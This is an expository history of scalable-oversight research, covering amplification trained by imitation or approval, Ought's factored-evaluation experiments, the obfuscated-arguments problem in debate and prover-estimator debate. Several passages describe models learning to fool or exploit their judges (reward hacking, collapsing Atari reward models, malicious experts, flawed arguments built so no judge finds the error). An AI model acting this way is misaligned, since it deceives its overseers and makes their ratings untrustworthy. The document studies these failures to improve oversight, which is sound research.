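Saunders also wanted to know how learning to act could improve the judge. In an Atari game, for example, an amplified system could learn to rate the available actions, and a second model could train on those ratings to choose the best action. The second model might become a good player without making the amplified system any better at rating actions, in which case the process would stop improving after one round.

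His answer was that judging an action involves smaller questions, and the system can learn to answer some of those by reward as well. He gave a chain of three:

- "What is a good action to take from state $S$?" The model learns to give actions that the judge rates highly.
- "How good is action $A$ from state $S$?" The model learns to imitate an amplified reasoner, which asks for the most useful information about the action's consequences.
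- "What is the most useful information about the consequences of action $A$?" The model learns to give information that the judge finds useful.

Suppose the model learns that the most useful fact about a jump is that it lands on an enemy. The amplified reasoner can then rate the jump more accurately, and the player gets a better training signal. The improvement comes from training the model to answer the judge's questions, not only to play the game well.

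This also means the system could learn to break down problems better than the people who trained it. Saunders saw this as an advantage, but warned that many such updates could make the system behave very differently from its original human demonstrators.

### Is the first update really imitation?

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that both of Saunders's updates were reinforcement learning. Replacing $M_2$'s rating with any other reward turns the first update into a standard mix of random search and gradient steps. In Shah's version of imitation, the model would learn to reproduce $M_2$'s own answers, and $M_2$ would never need to rate anything.

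Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, argued that if $M_2$ searches only a few answers because a wider search would be unsafe, a faithful imitator should copy that restraint. William_S replied that he was describing imitation of a human who could do anything, including search all possible answers for the one with the highest rating. Developers could tell the human to search less, but it might be hard to do this without making the system less capable. Imitation therefore guards against extreme search only if the teacher avoids it too.

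Shah also asked why distillation needed reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually deals with long sequences of decisions, where it is hard to tell which earlier action caused a later reward, but a judge who rates an answer gives the reward immediately. Christiano replied that the model still writes its answer one word at a time, so it needs the REINFORCE algorithm and a *value function*, which estimates the reward to expect from the answer so far. He added that people could also call the problem a *contextual bandit*, the usual name for a setting with one decision and one reward.

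Shah suggested making this precise by treating the question plus the unfinished answer as the state and each added word as an action. The reward is zero until the answer is complete, and then it is the judge's rating.

A value function can make the credit more accurate. Suppose half-finished advice about eye surgery has an expected rating of 0.5, and the model then writes a false sentence about the risks, which lowers the expected rating to 0.2. If the finished advice is rated 0.2, subtracting the value function's estimate from that rating gives the words after the false sentence zero credit. A constant baseline of 0.5 would give each of those words −0.3 for a mistake the model had already made.

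One-step approval later became part of a training method called MONA. David Lindner explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the agent gets an immediate reward, which mostly reflects outcomes, and an approval reward for how much sense the action makes in the long term. The agent tries to maximise the sum of the two at each step, so the long-term thinking comes from the human's approval.

### When the student can't copy the teacher

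Christiano's main argument for reward over imitation appears in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. He describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and knocks over the pile the other 5%. The robot can't stack blocks that quickly. It can either succeed in ten seconds or fail in almost exactly the same way as the person, and by many natural definitions of imitation, it imitates the person best by failing every time.

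To see why, let $q$ be the probability that the robot fails, and $\varepsilon$ the tiny probability that it manages a fast stack. The usual imitation loss penalises the robot for giving low probability to what the person does:

$$L(q) = -0.95 \ln \varepsilon - 0.05 \ln q$$

The robot can't improve the first term, because it can't stack quickly. It can reduce the second term by failing more often, so the loss is lowest when $q$ is as close to 1 as possible. Slow success doesn't appear in the formula, because the person never stacks slowly. A judge who gave 1 for a fast stack, 0.9 for a slow one and 0 for a collapse would teach the robot to stack slowly.

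A better measure of distance could also fix this example, by treating a slow stack as nearly the same as a fast one. Such a measure is much harder to write for text answers, but a judge's ratings can replace it there.

The same problem can arise with the eye surgery question. Suppose the teacher, a large amplified system, can read scans of patients' corneas. It recommends surgery to the 90% whose corneas are thick enough and glasses to the other 10%. A small student model can't interpret the scans, so it can't tell the two groups apart, but it could tell patients to have a doctor check their corneas first. The teacher never gives this answer, because it has already checked. The ratings below are invented for the example.

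| Student's answer | Rating if corneas are thick enough (90%) | Rating if corneas are too thin (10%) | Average rating | How often the teacher says it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have surgery | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 90% |
| Keep your glasses | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 10% |
| Have a doctor check first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0% |

The best imitation recommends surgery to 90% of patients at random, including 90% of those for whom it's dangerous. Its average rating is 0.89. A student trained on the ratings can learn to recommend a check, which is rated 0.95 and avoids the dangerous advice.

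Reward only helps if the student sometimes suggests a check during training, so that the judge can reward it. The judge must also rate accurately how bad each mistake is. If it gave the dangerous advice 0.6 instead of 0, recommending surgery to everyone would earn 0.96 on average, and training would favour it. Imitation doesn't need these ratings, but it only works if the student can copy the teacher.

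Christiano was mostly thinking about students of an amplified system. A developer might build a model large enough to imitate one person, but each round of amplification makes the teacher more capable, and eventually the student can't imitate it. Dai suggested that the teacher could simplify its work, as an adult does for a child, and use trial and error to find what the student can learn. Christiano had proposed something similar, called *meeting halfway*, in which a second model learns to tell the teacher's behaviour from the student's and helps the teacher act more like the student. But he noted that finding a way to do a task within the student's abilities can be much harder than doing the task.

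Imitation is still attractive for safety because an exact copy of a person never does anything the person wouldn't do, but Christiano pointed out that an inexact copy has no such guarantee. Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and conclude that all six are flawed.

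### Long training and flaws in the judge

Dai worried that reinforcement learning would eventually find answers that fooled the judge. Suppose $M_2$ rates some bad answer very highly. If training continues for long enough, the model will probably write that answer by chance. Even an answer that appears only once in a million samples has a better-than-even chance of appearing within 700,000. The update will then make the answer more likely, and repeated rewards can reinforce it until the model gives it almost every time, without planning any deception.

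Something like this had already happened with Atari games. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The predicted score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. They suggest continued human feedback can help, because the user can spot and correct the exploits as the agent finds them. They also cite successful uses of learned rewards in Atari games and robot-control tasks. Dai thought such successes might only show that the training had used too little computation to find the flaws in the learned rewards. Researchers have since seen language models exploit their judges.

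William_S agreed the problem was real, but thought it affected his search-and-imitate update as well. He hoped the judge could spend more effort on each new answer as training went on, or could reject anything doubtful, even if that meant rejecting many good answers. He admitted that both ideas still needed work.

Christiano suggested keeping the trained policy close to one that tries to imitate the teacher. A standard way to do this is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the imitating policy $\pi_0$:

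$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \pi}[R(X)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(X)\,e^{R(X)/\beta}$.

Suppose the imitating policy gives a harmful answer one time in a million and otherwise gives good answers. The judge mistakenly rates the harmful answer 1.0 and the good ones 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives the harmful answer about seven times in a million. With $\beta = 0.01$, it gives it 99.8% of the time. A strong penalty protects against rare mistakes by the judge, but it also limits how much the policy can learn from the judge's correct ratings.

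Dai had suggested another limit, *quantilization*, in which the system picks at random from the better answers instead of always taking the best one. This has a similar drawback, because the system loses some of the best answers along with the exploits.

Christiano thought such limits might help, but he was more concerned that developers would have to fix the judge anyway. Searching many possible actions for the one with the highest rating is powerful, and a system that couldn't do this might lose out to one that could. People inside the amplified system would also search for good answers, so imitation wouldn't remove the problem.

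Dai replied that a search by the judge is likely to be safer than a search by the training algorithm. The judge knows the question and can decide how many answers to consider, or avoid types that might mislead it. The training algorithm applies the same rules to every question, and its designers have to choose those rules in advance.

Christiano mostly hoped to solve the problem with *security amplification*, which aims to make the amplified judge harder to fool than the people and models inside it. He recognised that this would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human. Training could introduce new ones, and the model might be unable to learn a secure policy.

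### Different ways to divide the work

Ought adopted factored evaluation in 2019, partly because it made experiments with people easier to run. Shah had a separate concern about the approach. The developer would repeatedly train a model to judge the task, and would then need another model to do the task or have to train the same model for both. If judging and doing the task divide into different subquestions, training on judging might not help much with doing, so factored generation would have an advantage.

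With the fantasy novel, for example, a writer could divide the work into inventing a world, planning the plot and drafting chapters, while a judge could divide the evaluation into checking for contradictions, summarising the plot and assessing the prose. A model could become excellent at finding contradictions without learning to invent a world.

In *Capability amplification*, Christiano suggests that evaluating experts' arguments contains most of the same difficulties as solving problems from scratch. Once a group can evaluate arguments well, it can produce them much more easily. Saunders's Atari example also has one system learn to answer both kinds of question. But neither had tested how much a model's skill at judging answers would carry over to producing them. Shah thought switching from imitation to reinforcement learning would be worthwhile if reinforcement learning worked significantly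 better.

### Hubinger's comparison

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares *imitative amplification*, where a model learns to copy a human who can consult it, with *approval-based amplification*, where the model learns to maximise that human's approval. For each, Hubinger asks whether the training goal is a good one, whether the model would adopt it, whether developers could afford the training, and whether the resulting model would be useful enough.

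He prefers imitation because it's easier to describe what perfect training would produce. Perfect imitation training would produce a model that behaves like an enormous tree of humans consulting one another, known as HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). Someone could try to make the tree safe by choosing the humans carefully and giving them good instructions. Perfect approval training would instead produce a tree of alternating humans and models, with each model trying to maximise the approval of the human below it. Any of those models could learn to game its judge, so it's much harder to predict how the whole tree would behave.

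Approval could also encourage a model to hide facts from the human or make its internal workings harder to inspect. But training a model to give helpful information might produce a better judge, which could catch more problems. Hubinger therefore leaves open which method would make it easier to check what a model had learned.

The case for approval is stronger on efficiency and usefulness. If judging is easier than doing, a model may learn more efficiently from human ratings than from a simple measure of its distance from a demonstration, although a powerful language model might measure that distance well. A model trained for approval might also find ideas that no human would have thought of, whereas an imitator would be limited to what a tree of humans could produce. But some of these ideas could be convincing and wrong. If it took years to discover this, approval-based amplification would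 look better at first than it was.

In Hubinger's description, perfect imitation requires unlimited data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Christiano's block-stacking robot lacks these conditions. A real student might imitate the tree badly, so showing that the tree was safe wouldn't show that the student was safe.

Hubinger notes that approval could also produce HCH if the human wrote an answer first and then rated the model's answer by how close it was. This would again require a good measure of the distance between answers. He doubts that it would prevent gaming, since seeing the model's answer might change how the human thinks about the rating.

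Saunders thought imitation was probably safer for problems that people could solve without searching for the most highly rated answer, so he wanted to use it wherever possible and otherwise fall back on approval. But he suspected that many problems would need such a search, including finding better ways to break down questions than humans use. For those problems, developers could limit the risk with automatic checks that rejected any answer outside a set they had defined as safe.

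## 2019–2020: Ought's design and its tests with people

Every proposal for training a model on a judge's approval needed a judge who could tell good answers from bad ones on very hard questions. Ought, which Saunders joined in May 2019, tested whether groups of people could do this by splitting up the judgement. It used people because the language models of the time weren't good enough. Ought had used GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, to build a system that broke factual questions into parts and searched Google for each part. The system answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On estimation problems, such as the number of cells in a tiny species of frog, the model's way of splitting the question matched a person's only 15% of the time.

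### From one hard question to several easy ones

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the annotated slides of Stuhlmüller's 2019 talk, assumes that experts care only about their score. For a person, the score might be a payment, and for a model it is the reward. The patient therefore has to score the advice on eye surgery so that honest, useful advice earns the highest score.

The patient can't choose between the two answers to the main question, so they ask which factors matter. Two experts answer that too, but the patient can't tell whose list is better, so they move on to the question about Reddit posts.

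| Question | Competing answers | How a judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Should I have surgery or keep my glasses? | No, it's too risky / Yes, it pays for itself | Compare surgery and glasses on the factors that matter |
| What factors should I consider? | Appearance, effectiveness / Fraud, mutations | Compare each list with what the posts and a recent clinical trial mention |
| What factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss? | Appearance, cost, risk of complications / Fraud, cancer risk | Read the posts |

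The verdicts then pass back up the table. A judge reads the posts and picks "appearance, cost, risk of complications". With that answer and a similar one about the clinical trial, another judge can see that "appearance, effectiveness" is the better list of factors. The patient then asks how surgery and glasses compare on those factors, which leads to more subquestions, before picking "no" or "yes". At each level, the expert whose answer wins gets the reward.

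The same procedure applies at every level:

1. A judge sees a question and two answers.
2. If the judge can tell which answer is better, they choose it and stop.
3. Otherwise, the judge asks a subquestion, and both experts answer it.
4. A different judge, who sees only the subquestion and its two answers, applies this whole procedure to them and returns the better answer.
5. The first judge reads that answer and goes back to step 2.

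The procedure finishes only if every chain of subquestions ends in a question that a judge can answer directly. To train a language model this way, developers would sample two answers from the model and use the judge's choice as the reward. Ought describes this as effectively the same as amplification that uses reinforcement learning for the distillation step.

Stuhlmüller demonstrated the procedure with Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. The judge, who hadn't read the Wikipedia article about the project, had to decide whether the plan could have worked. According to one answer, it had fundamental problems. According to the other, it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it.

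The judge asked for the best argument for preferring one answer to the other. An expert replied that the television show *MythBusters* had built a boat out of pykrete. A second judge, who had to decide how strong this argument was, asked whether the presenters had doubted that pykrete would work at full scale, which might rebut the argument. A third judge saw two answers to that question, each with a quotation from the article. According to one quotation, pykrete was bulletproof. According to the other, the presenters had built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. The third judge could choose between these answers without knowing anything else about the project.

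### Why Ought stopped breaking up the tasks

Until March 2019, participants in Ought's experiments had used factored generation. Ought gave four reasons for switching to factored evaluation:

1. Some experts can already produce good answers. Rebuilding their abilities out of small steps wastes effort if a judge can evaluate what they produce, and the same goes for models that learn a task as a whole.
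2. Evaluating a solution is often easier than finding one, as with Sudoku.
3. Any interesting task needed an enormous tree of subtasks.
4. Factored evaluation shows a model which of its imperfect answers are better.

Ought had considered shrinking the trees by letting an expert answer whole branches, so that participants only had to work through the hardest ones. An opponent could choose those branches and would win by finding one where the breakdown failed. But a system in which experts supply answers and opponents attack them is very close to factored evaluation.

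### Honest and malicious experts

Ought's first factored evaluation experiments used reading comprehension. In one version, the judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, or roughly a hundred words, so they never saw the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a wrong one.

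The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started a new round with a different judge, who had to pick between the experts' two replies. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the text and their locations, so every chain of questions could end in evidence that a judge could trust.

Stuhlmüller explained that the malicious expert won by getting the judge to accept a plausible answer that anyone who read the whole article would recognise as wrong. The honest expert earned nothing extra for winning. Ought asked them to be accurate and trusted them to do it.

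The malicious expert stands in for a model that has learned to exploit its judge, which Dai worried could result from long training. Showing that the incentives work would require the honest answer to win against every possible malicious strategy, and people may not think of the best ones. According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, Ought tried to compensate by giving the malicious expert many advantages that the honest one didn't have.

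### Slow trees and missing strategies

Ought ran the experiments as a game, hoping that participants would discover good ways of questioning experts as they tried to win. Participants invented tactics, but many worked only under the game's particular rules or only for Pitchfork reviews. Ought concluded that developing good general strategies would take a few people working full-time, preferably with a background in probability and logic.

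Participants and staff proposed several strategies that seemed more general. These included splitting each answer into claims and asking for evidence for each, and asking the experts how likely each answer was to be the better one and which parts might be misleading. Christiano and Saunders suggested asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to decide, and then following it. Saunders also suggested having the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in advance, so that judges only had to check it. Ought thought all of these had promise but that none was good enough by itself.

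Factored evaluation also needed large trees. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on one tree for more than two months. They asked 42 subquestions and completed 195 assignments without choosing an answer to the original question.

If each judge asks three subquestions, a full tree with five levels below the original question needs $1+3+9+27+81+243 = 364$ judgements. To limit this growth, Ought used a rule called *Most Interesting Branch*, in which the two experts agree on a single path down the tree and defer to each other's answers everywhere else. In this example, judges would make six judgements instead of 364.

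The rule depends on the honest expert knowing where the other expert's answer goes wrong. If the mistake is in a branch that nobody explores, the honest expert has already conceded it.

By October 2019, Ought hadn't shown that factored evaluation worked reliably even for reading comprehension. Shah thought the experiments were still too exploratory to support big conclusions. He took the difficulty of finding strategies as a sign that human judges would need training.

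### How errors add up

Ought also found that malicious experts sometimes won because a judge had misread a question or a text. Such slips matter more in a long chain of judgements. If each of $n$ judgements is wrong with probability $e$, and one mistake is enough to spoil the result, the chance of failure is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

A judge with a 5% error rate would seem very reliable on any one question, but a chain that needs ten independent judgements all to be right would fail with probability $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

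Ought's remedy was to give the same question to several people and take a vote. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong or if all three are:

$$3e^2(1-e)+e^3 = 3(0.05)^2(0.95)+(0.05)^3 = 0.00725$$

Ten of these majority votes in a row fail about 7% of the time. The improvement costs three times as many judgements.

This calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 3% of the questions mislead everyone, and that independent mistakes on the rest bring each person's error rate to 5%. At least one of ten majority votes is then wrong about 27% of the time. Adding more voters hardly helps, since the misleading questions alone cause a failure 26% of the time. A malicious expert has a strong incentive to look for such questions.

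### Judging film reviews one step at a time

In January 2020, Ought published a simpler experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert wrote out the whole argument in advance, much as Saunders had suggested, and each judge checked one step of it, so the judges no longer had to think of subquestions.

The expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations intended to undermine each step.

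Ought compared three versions of each argument:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, some judges saw one subclaim with quotations for and against it. Others saw the main claim with all its subclaims, and had to say how likely it was if the subclaims were true.

Judges never read the review or the other steps of the argument. At least four people judged each step, each giving it a probability between 0% and 100%. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. Its judges saw less than the judge in AI safety via debate, a scheme Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge usually sees the entire exchange.

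To combine the judges' probabilities for a step, Ought chose a percentile and a threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step passes if the threshold is below 17.5%. A low percentile gives more weight to the most doubtful judges.

The main analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgements in total. The depth-2 versions had about four steps each. For the results in the table, Ought chose the percentile and threshold at each depth that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two further arguments.

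| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims rejected | 26 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 24 of 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been about 51% accurate, so even the best result is a modest improvement. Ought also chose the settings after seeing the data, which inflates the results in all three columns. At depth 0, judges had no evidence and got only 20 of 51 claims right when they had to guess whether each was true, yet the fitted settings gave them 55% accuracy and no false acceptances.

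Ought concluded that evidence helped, because in many settings accuracy was better than chance at depths 1 and 2 but not at depth 0. Ought couldn't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1. This was disappointing, since factored evaluation is only useful for hard questions if adding levels lets judges evaluate things they otherwise couldn't.

Ought also checked whether judges could find the bad step in an argument. It took the 25th percentile of the judgements for each step and looked for steps where this was below 25%. Nine of the 25 arguments for false claims had such a step, compared with one of the 24 arguments for true claims. Judges could therefore detect some bad arguments, but 16 of the 25 had no step that scored that low.

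### Disagreement among the judges

Judges often gave very different probabilities for the same step. They all agreed that some true claims were obviously true, but showed no similar agreement about false claims. They also tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average probability above 50%, even when the claim was false.

This made the results depend heavily on how Ought combined the judgements. At depth 2, using the 1st percentile with a threshold of 29% gave 67% accuracy. The 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% gave 59%, and the median with a threshold of 75% gave 55%.

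The 1st percentile is close to the lowest probability that any judge gave. Each depth-2 argument received about 32 judgements on average, so nearly any one of 32 people could reject it by strongly doubting a single step. This rule catches most false claims, but it also explains why Ought rejected more than half of the true ones. Used as a reward, it would give many good answers the same zero as the bad ones.

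Ought then studied the mistakes made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. In nine cases the judges had accepted a false claim, and in eight of those they had failed to notice that essential evidence was missing. Missing items are easy to overlook, which also makes it hard to check a list of nouns for omissions.

One of these arguments was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. Both sounded relevant, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation showed that evidence was missing.

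Short quotations could also be misleading. Someone arguing that a film was about high-school activists quoted the words "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer had used for immature adults. Several details in the review made this clear, including that one character had graduated from college. But they were scattered across a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could contain only about 200.

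With this setting, a false claim could pass only if about three-quarters of the judges rated every step above 50%, so a majority vote would have accepted it too. These mistakes weren't independent, because they came from what the judges could see, so adding more judges would have done little to correct them.

Judges also rejected 12 true claims. In six cases, the evidence was too indirect for a small argument. For example, a review's long description of a film's scenes might show that the film was good without any single sentence saying so. Errors by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections. Ought suggested larger trees for the indirect evidence and more checks on the experts' work, but hadn't yet tried either.

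The experiment had other weaknesses. Ought's staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and they chose claims that suited a depth-2 argument. Some depth-2 judges could read more text than the depth-1 judges, which should have given depth 2 an advantage. Ought tried to prevent participants from judging several steps of the same argument, but some did, and Ought excluded the judgements that participants said this had affected. Ought presented the work as exploratory and recommended fixing the settings in advance next time.

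### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Better judges and clearer instructions might fix many of these problems, but Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found one that they couldn't fix. They had people debate physics questions in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had missed at least one easy physics question. The dishonest debater could often make an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

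Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it, and therefore none at all. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false, but can't say which without doing part of the work of factoring the number.

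The judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, since it obviously depends on a very hard problem. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for building them. To defend a false claim $F$, the debater picks a statement $A$ that seems about 50% likely to be true, and argues for two things:

- $A$ is true.
- If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

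Exactly one of these is false, the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true. The debater can then split each one in the same way with another uncertain statement. Two rounds give four steps and ten give 1,024, still with only one false step. After ten rounds, a judge who follows a single random path has about a 0.1% chance of reaching it.

Most Interesting Branch fails here because the honest expert doesn't know which branch to choose. Checking every step, as Ought did with the film reviews, also works badly. If a majority of three judges wrongly rejects 0.725% of good steps, as in the earlier calculation, it will reject about seven steps of an honest argument with 1,024 steps. Even if it always recognises the false step in the dishonest argument, it will reject about eight steps there, so the two arguments will look almost the same.

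The honest debater's arguments could be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two of them, expanding less than half of each, and already had about 30 steps. In the smallest steps, one debater might be nearly 100% sure and the other 96% sure, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest one. Barnes and Christiano considered this requirement unreasonable. Ought's judges had disagreed by much more than a few percentage points about far simpler steps.

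The problem also affects amplification. A model could break a question into subquestions it doesn't know how to answer, and the developers couldn't always tell that breakdown from a good one without checking the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it's small enough to check for a single mistake, or robust enough that it would take many mistakes to make it wrong. They believed many important decisions don't have arguments like that. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in their physics arguments.

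Their debates also exposed a problem with rewarding only the winner. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater's answer will look better 98% of the time. A graded reward fixes this by scoring each debater on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. The honest debater then averages −0.10 and the dishonest one −0.18, because the dishonest debater scores very badly in the rare case that the claim is false.

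### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed debate rules that don't require the honest side to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, breaks its claim into subclaims. Another, the *estimator*, estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judge settles the final one.

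Suppose the prover's argument has four subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither model can identify which one. The estimator gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. It can still reject the main claim, because it assigns a 0% chance to all four being true.

Now suppose the prover says that 75% is too low for one of the subclaims. If the prover's reward is the difference between the truth (1 or 0) and the estimate, it gains 0.25 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 if it's false. On average, it earns

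$$0.75 \times 0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0$$

Saying that 75% is too high also earns zero on average. The prover can gain only if it has information about the subclaims that the estimator's probabilities don't reflect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with a limited multiple of the prover's computing power can always produce probabilities that let the prover gain only a small amount on average. A prover therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument.

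An honest prover has a different problem, because the estimator can reject a sound argument by doubting each subclaim a little. Suppose all four subclaims are true and the prover knows it, but the estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true and claims that one of them must be false. The estimator is then completely wrong about the main claim but only 0.25 away from the truth on each subclaim. The possible rewards therefore grow in each round, so that the estimator eventually loses more than it gained by rejecting the honest argument.

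How fast they must grow depends on how sensitive the argument is to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *$\rho$-stable* if, at every step, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. A lower $\rho$ means a more robust argument.

For example, suppose the claim is that most of 12 studies show that a drug works, and eight of them do. Overturning any two of the eight would remove the majority. If someone overturns two at random, each of the eight is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is always wrong, so $\rho = 4$. An argument with 12 steps that all have to be correct has $\rho = 12$, because a single randomly chosen error makes the conclusion wrong.

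This difference has a large effect on training because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. With four rounds, that means hundreds of debates for $\rho = 4$ and more than 20,000 for $\rho = 12$. Each extra subclaim per level of an argument also multiplies the bound on the estimator's computing needs by about eight.

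The guarantee for honest provers assumes that the prover can find a stable argument and has the correct answer to every subclaim in it. If it has only an unstable argument, the rules favour rejecting it, even when it's correct. Dishonest arguments still lose, so this failure makes the method less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a program to check mathematical proofs, where every step has to be right. The guarantees apply on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. Training has to update the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the estimator stays accurate as the prover changes.

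A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem. The first version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, while the revision uses the separate probability of each subclaim.

In practice, stable arguments probably need independent evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, by a writer who doesn't work on debate, examines a construction in the first version that makes arguments stable by taking a majority vote over pieces of evidence. The construction assumes that the pieces are independent, which the judge can't verify. Ten Reddit posts about eye surgery might look like ten pieces of evidence but all repeat the same newspaper article.

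Barnes was impressed by the mathematics. But in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a simplified account of the protocol and its proofs, she said the protocol shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The original difficulty was accepting honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones, and the new rules let the judge do so only when the honest arguments are stable.

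Early tests with language models have had mixed results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models under the prover-estimator rules on questions with checkable answers about long texts. They found that the incentives were misaligned even though the rewards matched the theory. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reported better results with the more usual form of debate, in which two models argue before a model judge. On maths tasks, this reduced the reward hacking that appeared when a single model trained directly on the judge's scores.

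## 2021–2024: language models take over the judging

Ought ran its tests with people because GPT-2 was too weak to use. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could summarise a passage and answer simple questions about it. Over the next four years, researchers used such models first to prepare material for human judges, then to point out flaws for the judges to consider, and finally to judge the answers.

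### Summarising novels in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano and Leike, trained GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. A person normally has to read a novel to judge a summary of it, which would have made each piece of training data over 50 times as expensive. The researchers therefore broke up the task. A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one, then summarises those summaries in groups, repeating this until only one is left. If every summary is a tenth as long as its input, a novel of 100,000 words shrinks to 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100.

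At each level, human judges compared two summaries of the same input, which was either a passage or a set of lower-level summaries, so they never had to read the whole book. A reward model learned from these comparisons, and the policy then trained on its rewards.

To test the result, the researchers paid people to read 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people, and many read like lists of events.

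Mistakes in the lowest-level summaries also carried over into the levels above. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A judge at the next level sees that summary instead of the passage, so they cannot correct it. Ratings for whole books were lower than ratings for any individual step.

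The project also compared training by imitation with training by reward. On summaries of single passages, a model trained on 10,000 human-written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one that imitated 20,000 human-written summaries. With half as much data, the two methods did about equally well. People also made a comparison in a third of the time it took to write a summary, which supports the view that judging work takes less effort than doing it.

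Language models can now process a whole novel at once, so a book no longer has to be split up just because it is long. But a person who hasn't read the book still can't easily judge a summary of it.

### Models that point out flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) broke up the judging of an answer but not the task itself. William Saunders had by then moved from Ought to OpenAI. The paper's model reads a text, a question and an answer, and writes a critique of the answer. In one example, a story describes a quiet king who never gives orders, and the answer gives the setting as a medieval kingdom. The model's critique is that the story is set in a video game. The story ends with the words "Minecraft Steve", so a judge can quickly confirm the critique.

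The researchers asked people to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of long texts. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques written by the model. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. For summaries the model had written itself, the critiques raised the share in which people found any flaw from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

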